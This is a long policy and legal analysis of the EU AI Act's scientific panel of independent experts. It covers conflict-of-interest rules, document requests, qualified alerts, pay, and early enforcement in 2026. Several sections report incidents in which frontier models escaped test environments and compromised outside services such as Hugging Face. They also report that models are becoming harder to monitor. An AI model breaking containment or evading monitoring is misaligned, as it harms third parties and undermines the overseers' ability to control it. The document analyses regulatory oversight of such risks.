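Holding a view on systemic risk should not normally exclude anyone from the panel. Most people who have studied the subject for years have reached some conclusion about it, so excluding them would leave mostly newcomers. A member's impartiality becomes doubtful when they have already taken a position on the case itself. For example, someone who has publicly demanded the withdrawal of a particular model should not lead the panel's work on that model, but could still advise on how to measure training computation.

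### Informed experts and the risk of capture

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, takes the strictest view of these cases. In its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who held that conflicts of interest cannot be managed and must be eliminated. On their view, no grant from an AI company would be acceptable, even if a panel member stayed out of cases about that company, because the money could affect how a researcher sees the whole industry.

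The letter also gave a legal reason for strictness. In March 2024 the drug company D&A Pharma won a case against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency over the impartiality of expert advice. Shrishak and Ryan predicted that AI providers would win similar cases if the panel was not objectively impartial. The risk is real because a provider facing a large fine will have lawyers check every declaration.

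Zenner took the opposite view, writing that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models. He thought this was acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. He also wanted younger people with hands-on experience, and considered independent evaluators essential.

The main disagreement is over whether there are enough independent experts. Shrishak and Ryan thought the Commission would easily find enough excellent academics without conflicts of interest, since the EU and its member states fund so many of them. That is probably true in fields such as law, statistics or computer security, and hundreds of people did apply. It is less convincing for testing frontier models, because companies control access to the models, and many people with experience testing them have worked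 for a company or with its permission. Banning all ties to AI companies would remove some of the members best able to notice a misleading safety report.

Zenner's idea of a balanced group has a different weakness, because a rapporteur and two contributors usually handle a single task, and one person's tie to the company could taint their advice. In a vote of all 60 members, a few conflicted people cannot decide the result, but balance across the panel would not help the Commission much if a provider challenged the smaller group's advice in court.

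The regulation combines the two approaches fairly well, since it allows wide membership while letting the Commission choose people without conflicts for each task. Experts with closer links to industry can also contribute through the Advisory Forum, as Shrishak and Ryan suggested. The forum's 174 members include companies (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026), so the Commission can hear from them without giving them a place on the panel.

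Much then depends on how strictly the Commission applies the rules. Outsiders can check only part of this, but the published declarations help. In *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024), the campaign group Testbiotech used official declarations to examine the 16 members of an EU food safety panel on genetically engineered organisms. It objected that many of them helped to develop genetically engineered plants and that some had links to industry. Anyone can examine the AI panel's declarations in the same way, although the Commission asks search engines not to list them.

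The regulation does not require the Commission to publish its assessment of each declaration or any restrictions it imposes. If a professor's declaration lists a grant from an AI company, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the professor took part in the panel's work on that company. The Commission could fix this without changing the selection rules by publishing, with each opinion, the names of the members who drafted it and those who had to stand aside.

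## What the panel does and what information it can get

The scientific panel has no staff of its own and cannot demand documents from companies. Members need the Commission to request a provider's internal records for them, and the procedure involves at least 20 of the 60 members and several decisions by the AI Office.

### Advice, testing and help for national authorities

Article 68(3) of the AI Act lists the panel's tasks, and the European Commission repeated the list in its 2025 call for members. Most of the tasks concern general-purpose models and the systems built on them. The panel advises on how to classify models, helps develop evaluation methods, benchmarks and templates, and can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a possible systemic risk.

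Advice on classification matters most in borderline cases. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, slightly below the level at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. If the model matches leading models on difficult tests, the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, and the provider would probably object. The AI Office could then ask the panel whether the tests measure the right capabilities.

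The panel can also help market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise most AI systems. An authority investigating a recruitment tool, for example, might need an expert to work out whether a fault lies in the tool or its underlying model. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation on the panel, the authority sends the AI Office a request stating its purpose and why it needs the panel's help. The office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request. It considers the panel's capacity and whether all member states have effective access to the experts, and it must give reasons for a refusal. The panel can also support cross-border investigations.

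The Commission can appoint a panel member as an evaluator under Article 92(2) to test a model on its behalf. This role can conflict with the member's panel work, which is to give independent advice. For example, a member who tested a model in March and drafted the panel's advice on the results in April would be judging their own work. Before appointing a member as an evaluator, the Commission must therefore check whether the appointment could affect their independence in a panel task they already have. If it could, another member takes over that task.

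### The secretariat and the rapporteurs

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, processes requests from national authorities, organises hearings and publishes the panel's documents. It also proposes the panel's rules of procedure, which members adopt by simple majority, but only with the secretariat's agreement.

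A part-time panel needs this kind of support, and the AI Office's staff know which questions are urgent. The disadvantage is that the office helps to run the body that advises it. The Joint Research Centre's involvement reduces this problem only slightly, because the centre is also part of the Commission.

Small groups of members do most of the panel's work. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors. In choosing them, the Commission considers members' expertise and availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. It must also consult members before appointing them, and members can express interest in a task.

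The official texts are inconsistent about who makes these appointments. Article 7 of the implementing regulation gives the decision to the Commission, while two later articles refer to appointments by the secretariat. The regulation's introductory recitals give the job to the chair and the secretariat together. The 2025 call also names the secretariat, and allows "one or more contributors" instead of two. Article 7 is the best guide, because recitals explain a law without creating rules and a call for applications cannot change a regulation. Whether the Commission or its secretariat signs the appointment makes little difference. The chair's role matters more, because the chair would share the decision under the recitals, while under Article 7 the Commission only has to listen to the chair's view.

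The panel can also hold hearings with companies, researchers and other interested groups. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The regulation does not oblige anyone to attend, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. A company is therefore unlikely to reveal the details of a security failure at a hearing, though a hearing could still help members understand how companies usually monitor their models.

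### What members are paid

Members receive a fee only when they work as a rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. Under the call, they are also expected to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them and comment on documents without a fee. The Commission reimburses travel and, where the secretariat considers it appropriate, subsistence.

Neither the regulation nor the call sets a daily rate or a limit on paid days. The regulation refers to the Commission's existing rules, particularly Article 237 of the EU's 2018 Financial Regulation. That article, *Remunerated external experts* (2018), covers contracts worth less than certain public procurement thresholds. Experts hired under it receive at most €450 a day, according to the *Experts* page of CINEA, the EU's climate and infrastructure agency. The panel's rate is probably the same.

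The Commission also pays €450 a day to the outside experts who help it manage EU funding programmes. The European Commission's *Contracts*, a guide for these experts, explains that the Commission calculates fees to the nearest half day and sets a maximum in each contract. Experts who travel can claim €168 a night for accommodation and €113 a day for meals and other costs. The Commission normally lets one person earn up to €90,000 in fees over four calendar years, equivalent to 200 days of work, or an average of 50 a year. The work usually comes in sessions of at most 15 days a year.

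These limits may not apply to the panel, but they help to estimate how much work it could do. If all 60 members worked 15 paid days a year, they would provide 900 days, about as much as four full-time employees. At 50 days each, the total would be 3,000 days, or nearly 14 full-time employees. Most members have university jobs, so the lower figure is probably more realistic. The panel can therefore give the AI Office expert judgement on selected questions, but it could not take over much of the AI safety unit's routine work.

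### How the panel requests a provider's documents

When the panel asks the Commission to obtain a provider's documents under Article 91(3) of the Act, the implementing regulation calls this a "request for assistance". Suppose the AI Office has asked the panel how to test whether AI agents stay inside a closed test environment. One company has reported publicly that its model got out of such an environment several times, but has not explained how. The rapporteur wants to read the records of those tests and would have to take the following steps:

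1. The rapporteur asks the other members for authorisation. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must agree.
2. The rapporteur sends the AI Office a request that names the rapporteur and contributors and states its purpose. It must show that they cannot complete the task without the documents, and that they are asking for no more than they need.
3. The AI Office assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, but the period starts only when the request is complete, and the office can ask for more information first.
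4. If the office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then sends the provider a formal request under Article 91.
5. Before seeing the reply, the rapporteur promises to use it only for the stated purpose and describes how they will keep it confidential. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
6. The rapporteur and the contributors get access by secure means for a limited time, which the office can extend.

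Precise requests are more likely to succeed at the second step. The rapporteur would have a good chance of getting the records of the tests in which the model got out, but a request for all the company's safety documents would almost certainly fail. Panel members, like the AI Office's own staff, therefore have to know roughly what a company's files contain before seeing them.

The two-week limit covers only the AI Office's assessment. The rapporteur also has to collect 20 authorisations, wait for the provider's reply and satisfy the office's security conditions, so the whole process could easily take more than a month. That is acceptable for advice on a testing method but slow after a serious incident.

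The AI Office also has a lot of discretion. Even when it finds a request necessary and proportionate, the regulation says only that it "may" prepare a decision. The office is under some outside control because it must regularly report the panel's requests and its own decisions to the AI Board, so member states would notice if it kept refusing.

Only three of the panel's 60 members can read what the provider sends. At least 17 of the 20 members needed to authorise a request will never see the reply. If the whole panel later votes on a conclusion drawn from the documents, 57 members will have to rely on what their three colleagues tell them. This limits the risk of leaks, and providers would probably object to sharing test records with 60 people at different institutions. But if the three misread a technical record, no other member can check it. The Commission could reduce the risk of misreading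 by choosing at least one contributor who knows the subject as well as the rapporteur does.

### When members start an investigation themselves

Members may decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert or carry out another panel task on their own initiative. They do not need the AI Office's permission to begin, but they may need its cooperation to get documents. Only a rapporteur can request assistance, and the Commission or its secretariat appoints rapporteurs.

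Suppose three members suspect that a model is better at finding software vulnerabilities than its provider has reported. They can study publications, test the public version of the model and ask for a hearing. To get the provider's internal test results, however, they need the Commission to appoint one of them as rapporteur and then the AI Office to approve the request. The office could stop them at either stage. It must give reasons for refusing a request and report the decision to the AI Board, but the regulation requires neither when the Commission declines to appoint a rapporteur.

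The text can also be read more generously, as allowing the Commission to appoint rapporteurs for investigations that members start themselves. Warning the AI Office about systemic risks is one of the tasks in Article 68(3), and Article 7 lets the Commission appoint a rapporteur for each of those tasks, with no exception for members' own investigations. Article 68(5) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the implementing rules to provide for "the scientific panel and its members" to request assistance. That provision would be almost meaningless if the Commission routinely refused to appoint rapporteurs for members' own investigations. Still, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur but does not have to.

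Some control is reasonable because, without it, a member could use the panel to pursue a company they dislike or to obtain commercially valuable information. Requiring an appointment lets the Commission check for conflicts of interest before anyone sees confidential files. But authorisation by 20 members already prevents one person from acting alone, and the AI Office can reject an unjustified request later. The additional requirement matters most when members disagree with the office itself, because they would then need help from the people whose judgement they were questioning. They might think, for example, that the office accepted a company's assurances too easily.

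The pay rules add to the problem because members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested. At €450 a day, a member would earn €4,500 for ten days' work on a question from the AI Office, but nothing for ten days on a self-initiated alert, even if appointed rapporteur. Some members will do the work anyway, particularly if their university or employer values it, but independent researchers may not be able to afford it.

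The rules of procedure could solve most of this without a change in the law. For instance, the secretariat could agree to propose a rapporteur for any investigation that 20 members support, and to give written reasons if the Commission declines. The Commission would keep its formal power to block an investigation.

### Meetings and work in 2026

The panel's first known contribution to enforcement followed a special meeting on 9 October 2026, which Virkkunen attended. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered incidents in which companies lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

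According to the European Commission, members then contributed questions to its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission says it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, another subject of the October meeting.

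This was much simpler than the formal procedure for obtaining documents. The Commission describes the requests as the AI Office's own, with questions from the panel, so members probably did not need 20 authorisations or proof of necessity. It is also quicker and lets experts improve a request before it reaches a company. But the regulation's access rules cover only documents obtained through a request for assistance, so members may not have a right to read the answers to their questions.

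The panel also began working with the Act's two other advisory bodies. Its chair and vice-chair, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës, discussed possible cooperation with the Advisory Forum on 16 November. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke to the AI Board (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). These contacts could be useful if the panel disagrees with the AI Office, since the Board receives the office's reports on refused requests.

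On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. In the morning, the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it needed scientific advice, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks;
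- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

These areas closely match the six lots of the AI Office's tender for technical assistance, so the panel could review the tests and risk thresholds that contractors produce. That would be a good use of a part-time group, because checking a test takes far less time than designing one. No area is devoted to measuring training computation, although classifying models depends on it and the call for members listed it as a field of expertise.

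The panel was still defining its initial work almost six months after the Commission appointed it for a two-year term. Part of the delay is understandable, since the enforcement powers took effect only in August and 60 people with other jobs need time to organise themselves. But the small groups that are supposed to produce the panel's advice had apparently done little by then.

The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's rules of procedure and its opinions "without undue delay". The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, contained members' biographies and declarations but no rules of procedure or opinions. The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, adopted its rules on 16 November. The secretariat may withhold an opinion, though not the rules of procedure, if publication would reveal trade secrets or harm the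 EU's strategic interests, so the panel could have given advice that has not been published.

The missing rules will affect how easily the panel can request documents, because they must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. If silence can count as authorisation, a rapporteur should easily get the required 20 members. Otherwise, the rapporteur will need explicit agreement from a third of the panel before the AI Office starts its assessment.

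## Qualified alerts about systemic risk

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose model. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must support it, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers. The panel has been able to issue alerts since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

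### The two grounds

Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (the risk ground) or meets the Article 51 conditions for a model with systemic risk (the classification ground).

Each part of the risk ground excludes something. Article 90 does not define the words, so the table below follows their ordinary meaning.

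| Words | What they exclude |
|---|---|
| "reason to suspect" | A rumour or hunch without evidence, although members need not prove the risk |
| "general-purpose AI model" | A tool built for one task, such as reading X-rays, or a fault that lies only in a product built on a model |
| "poses" | A risk that the provider has already removed, or that only some future model might create |
| "concrete" | A general worry about AI or the industry |
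| "identifiable" | A sense that a model is unsafe when nobody can say what harm it might do |
| "risk" | A breach of the rules that endangers nobody, such as a late document |
| "at Union level" | Harm confined to one customer or one country |

At the panel's special meeting in October 2026, members warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. These concerns are serious, but they are about the industry in general, so they are not "concrete" enough for an alert. Members would have had to name a model and explain what danger it posed.

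According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and the rules for such models apply to agents too. The panel could therefore issue an alert about the model inside a dangerous agent. This would be harder if the danger came only from how a customer had set up the agent, for instance by giving it the passwords to a bank's payment system.

"At Union level" is the vaguest part of the condition for an alert. A sensible test is whether the danger could spread across the EU or is too large for one national authority. A model that helped attackers break into software used by hospitals across Europe would meet this test, but one that gave wrong advice on Portuguese tax law would not. The phrase cannot mean that harm must occur in all 27 countries, because the panel could then hardly ever warn about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which start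 in one place.

Article 90 is inconsistent about which models it covers. The risk ground applies to any general-purpose model, but an alert must give the contact point of the provider of the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk concerned". A strict reading would prevent alerts about models not yet classified as having systemic risk. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the classification ground exists to identify such models.

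An alert on the classification ground does not require the model to be dangerous. Members might suspect that a company used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model and failed to notify the Commission. They could also argue that a model below that threshold has an equivalent impact. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. If the Commission then designates the model, the provider takes on the extra duties for systemic risk. Such an alert would be most useful when it concerns a developer that the AI Office is not watching closely, such as a small company whose new model unexpectedly matches the leading ones.

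### How an alert differs from other warnings

The AI Office also learns about problems from model providers, from companies that build on their models and from the panel's ordinary advice.

| Warning | Sender | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Experts suspect that a model could help attackers across the EU |
| Serious-incident report | The provider of a model with systemic risk | A company discloses that its model damaged another firm's systems |
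| Downstream complaint | A company that builds products on the model | A software firm says the provider withheld documentation it needs |
| Ordinary advice | Panel members, usually a group of three | Members recommend a better way to test a model |

Providers must report serious incidents, while the panel can decide whether to issue an alert. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine kinds of information for a provider's report, seven of which belong in the initial version. The provider has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The panel has no such deadline and can issue an alert before anything has gone wrong.

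Incident reports also depend on the provider's judgement. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The panel can issue an alert whether or not the provider considers the incident serious.

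Article 89 gives companies that build on a model the right to complain that its provider has infringed the Act. The panel can issue a qualified alert without alleging an infringement, because a model can be dangerous even if its provider has followed every rule. Employees and users can report suspected violations through confidential channels, which Fortune (2026) calls the Whistleblower Tool and the Compliance Tool. These reports go to the Commission, so the panel would probably hear of them only if the AI Office passed them on.

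Ordinary advice does not require a majority of the panel under the implementing regulation or a decision by the AI Office within two weeks. Members gave such advice when they contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which let them influence an investigation without having to vote on an alert.

### From draft to decision

Suppose three panel members decide to draft an alert about a model on sale throughout the EU because they suspect that its provider has understated how well the model can find software vulnerabilities.

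A draft alert must give the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and explain the reasons for the alert. The experts can add other relevant information, including evidence they have gathered themselves. A good draft would state which version of the model they tested, how they tested it and why the results suggest a danger beyond one country. Otherwise the AI Office is likely to ask follow-up questions.

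The three members then need 28 colleagues to agree. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members", which means a majority of the whole panel, not just of those who vote. A vote of 25 to 5 would therefore fail, and being absent has the same effect as voting no. The panel may add more detailed steps in its rules of procedure, such as a deadline for voting.

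The panel sends the alert through a secure interface provided by the AI Office. Security matters because evidence that a model can find vulnerabilities could also help an attacker. The interface must let the panel correct, modify or withdraw the alert, for example if the provider later releases a safer version.

The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It can ask for more information during that time, and the alert does not count as complete until the office gets an answer. Under the regulation, these questions go to the "requesting member", although an alert comes from the whole panel. The Commission probably copied the phrase from the rules on document requests, which have almost the same wording. It would help if the panel named one member to answer quickly, since a slow reply delays the decision.

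If the office decides to act, it can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which range from requesting information to having the model withdrawn. The two-week limit applies only to the decision on whether to act, so an evaluation that follows could take months. The office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it launches any measure. The panel's secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. These could be the three members who drafted the alert, but the regulation does not require it.

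If the office decides not to take any measure, it must close the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain why or to tell the AI Board, even though it must do both when it refuses the panel's request for a provider's documents. Member states might therefore never learn that 31 experts had warned about a model.

### What an alert adds

The Commission can request information, investigate systemic risks and designate a model without an alert from the panel, so an alert adds little to its legal powers.

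An alert mainly adds a deadline. Officials can leave their own concern about a model for months while they deal with more urgent cases, but they must act on an alert or close it within two weeks of receiving a complete version. An alert also gives the panel a role in what follows, because the secretariat must appoint the three advisers once the office launches a measure.

An alert could also help the Commission in court. A provider that objects to an intrusive evaluation may argue that the Commission singled it out without good reason. That argument is weaker if 31 independent experts have explained in writing why the model worries them. But if the office closed an alert and the model later caused the harm that the panel had predicted, officials would have to explain why they didn't act on the warning.

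This pressure depends partly on whether people find out about the alert. The secretariat must publish most of the panel's opinions, but the regulation does not mention publishing alerts. The panel could argue that an alert is an opinion. Even then, the secretariat would have good reason to withhold details of a dangerous capability, though it could publish the date of the alert and the office's decision.

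An alert is most useful when officials have missed a risk or are reluctant to confront a company, and least useful when the office is already investigating the same model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. Co-author Maarten Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel.

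Stan identified one of the models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's later technical report gave the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally. This difference affects whether the panel could have issued an alert.

The panel could not have issued a qualified alert in July, because Article 90 did not apply until 2 August. From that date it could have issued one about any danger that still existed.

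OpenAI's own account of the break-in clearly gave "reason to suspect" a risk. The risk was also concrete and identifiable, because the break-in had a known victim and showed how a model could cause harm without anyone intending it.

The risk was probably "at Union level". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews' account in Bot Mutiny. A single break-in is limited evidence of a danger to the whole EU, but a model that has escaped once could escape again and reach other services that many European companies share. Anthropic and Google reported similar incidents with their own models. Those incidents make another escape more plausible, although each alert must concern a particular model.

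The word "poses" is harder to apply because it refers to a current risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or have shut down the model and now use another. The research model would no longer have posed a risk if OpenAI had retired it by August, but the risk remained if the company was still running it with weak containment. Outsiders could not easily tell which was true, so the panel would have needed information from OpenAI or the AI Office.

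The classification ground would have added little in Sol's case, because a company's flagship is the model most likely to be in the systemic-risk class already. It could have mattered more for the research model, which might have had high-impact capabilities without the Commission being notified. But both grounds apply only to a "general-purpose AI model", and lawyers disagree about whether a model in testing counts as one.

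### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Luca Bertuzzi for Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put into service an agent that escaped during development.

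Zhang Ying explains the reasoning behind this view in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. The duties to document a model, test it and report incidents all depend on this step. On this reading, a company could train a very dangerous model and use it for years in its own laboratory without ever having to report to the AI Office. Zhang considers this a structural gap in the law.

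The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers' duties for systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower position, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

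The lifecycle argument works well for a model that a company eventually sells, because the AI Office can reasonably ask how the company tested it before release. The argument is weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell, because the lifecycle duties belong to the provider of a model on the market.

The escape argument would cover such a model, but it fits the Act's wording poorly. The Act describes making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company does not supply a model by letting it escape. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models in testing, because the Act is product legislation. He compared the problem to EU rules on product liability, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's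 consent. He asked whether an AI company need only say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

Recital 97 of the Act may give the Commission a better argument. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A research model that helps a company build its commercial models may be essential to those products, and a break-in that exposes personal data affects people's rights. Recitals help interpret a law but do not create duties, so this argument could still fail in court. But it supports Andrš's view that models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

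Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend on details such as which model escaped and whether its developer had already released it.

The case for an alert about Sol is fairly strong if the model was already on the EU market in July, because running another test on a commercial model does not turn it back into a research project. The capabilities that made the break-in possible would mostly be the same in the released and tested versions. This weakens the argument OpenAI might make that the tested version had reduced safeguards and was therefore a different, unreleased model. The case for an alert about the research model is much harder to decide, and probably only the Court of Justice can settle it.

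The panel would not have had to wait for the court, because it needs only a reason to suspect that the conditions are met. An alert could have explained the legal doubt and left the AI Office to decide which model it could act on. Still, a member who believed the Act did not cover the research model would have had good reason to vote against an alert about it.

### Whether the bar is too high

The European Commission had not announced any alert by the end of November 2026. Its page about the panel lists alerts among the panel's main tasks and mentions the special meeting in October, but neither that page nor its account of the November meeting reports an alert. The panel could have sent one confidentially, but this seems unlikely because it was still deciding the scope of its initial work. Members had been able to send alerts for less than four months, so the lack of alerts is weak evidence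 that the procedure does not work.

Even so, the panel will probably issue few alerts. Three members are enough to ask for a hearing and 20 can authorise a request for documents, but an alert needs 31. Many of those 31 will know little about the danger, since the panel includes lawyers and social scientists as well as machine-learning researchers. A careful legal scholar may abstain on a question about virology, which makes the majority harder to reach. If 15 members stood aside because of conflicts of interest or lack of expertise, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 45, or more than two-thirds.

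Members may also lack evidence, since they cannot get a provider's internal records without the Commission's help. Article 90 reduces this problem by requiring only a reason to suspect a risk, so published research and tests of a model's public version may be enough. But outsiders cannot test models that exist only inside a company, so for these the panel depends almost entirely on what the developer or the AI Office chooses to share. The law is also least clear for these models.

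The problem is worse because members receive no fee for work they initiate. If the office acts on an alert, the three members who then advise on the measures can probably claim a fee, since they are helping the office with its own case, but the members who prepared the alert are not paid for that work. This gives members a reason to work on the office's priorities, even though alerts are most useful for risks the office has overlooked.

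The office can also close even a well-argued alert without giving reasons. An alert can make inaction more embarrassing, but the office might still close it because it disagrees with the science, has too few staff, or fears a dispute with a powerful company or the US government. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

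The case for a high bar is also strong. The Commission explained in the regulation's recitals that it required a majority because of the "relevance and possible implications" of an alert for a provider. If news of an alert leaked, customers might drop a model before anyone checked the evidence. An alert could also lead to an evaluation in which outsiders examine a company's most valuable secrets. A company should not face these consequences because a few experts misread a test or dislike its business.

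Requiring a majority vote for an alert also protects the AI Office from receiving too many. If any three members could send one, a unit of about 40 people might have to assess several at once, each within two weeks, and would have less time for its own investigations. The requirement protects members as well, because a company can attack the reputations of three academics more easily than those of 31. If a vote fails, members can still raise the concern as advice.

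On balance, the majority requirement is reasonable for a formal warning about a named company. Its main weakness is delay, because part-time members may need weeks to read the evidence and vote while a dangerous model remains in use. The panel could reduce this delay through its rules of procedure, for example by setting a five-day voting deadline for urgent alerts and giving members a short assessment by colleagues who know the field. A silence procedure would be faster still, but an alert that passed because 25 members did not reply would carry less weight with the office and the courts.

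Letting the AI Office close an alert without explanation is harder to justify. Once 31 experts have agreed on a warning, writing a page of reasons would take the office little work and would show the panel what evidence was missing. The office could also report closed alerts to the AI Board, as it already does with refused document requests. Neither change would require amending the regulation, which does not prevent the office from doing more than the minimum.

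## How the expertise was used in 2026

By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies but had not announced any model evaluations under Article 92, corrective measures or fines. The AI Office's staff had mostly been writing questions and reading answers. The best-known test of a frontier model by an EU body took place at the cybersecurity agency ENISA, not at the AI Office.

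### Access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit security weaknesses better than most human experts. Officials feared that attackers could use it against important computer systems. The AI Office could ask Anthropic about the model, but the company did not have to answer. In the June parliamentary reply reported by Agence Europe, Virkkunen said that requests for information and access to models would become binding only in August.

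Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to make up for the missing powers by relying on alerts from the scientific panel for a year, and that it believed the AI Office could act on them from August 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Article 90's start date of August 2026, but the discrepancy had little practical effect because the panel still had no members when Anthropic announced Mythos.

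The Commission therefore had to persuade Anthropic to give it access to Mythos. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the EU access to a new model to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that once the powers began, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

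In late May, Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations test Mythos before its wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get access.

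ENISA could not immediately use the Mythos model that Anthropic had offered it. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source saying that the two sides had to agree on terms for "secure access" on the European side. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency did not yet have access to version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

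OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The contrast suggests that a developer's willingness to give access matters a great deal. But it makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because by September ENISA had probably built the secure arrangements it lacked in June.

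Commission officials did the negotiating and ENISA's specialists did the testing. The AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. More staff would not have solved this, since evaluators cannot test an unreleased model without access to it. Until August, the main obstacle was the law's timetable. The EU also had no secure system ready, which added to the delay and reflected a shortage of preparation and security engineering. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access to models, which could shorten the next negotiation.

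CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped with the code of practice, argued in June that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself (CEPS 2026). It complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for access. In-house evaluators would have faced the same refusal before August. They would be useful now because the Commission can demand access for an evaluation under Article 92, though there is no public sign that it did so for Mythos. ENISA's tests are not an evaluation under that article, so they cannot by themselves justify a request to mitigate a systemic risk.

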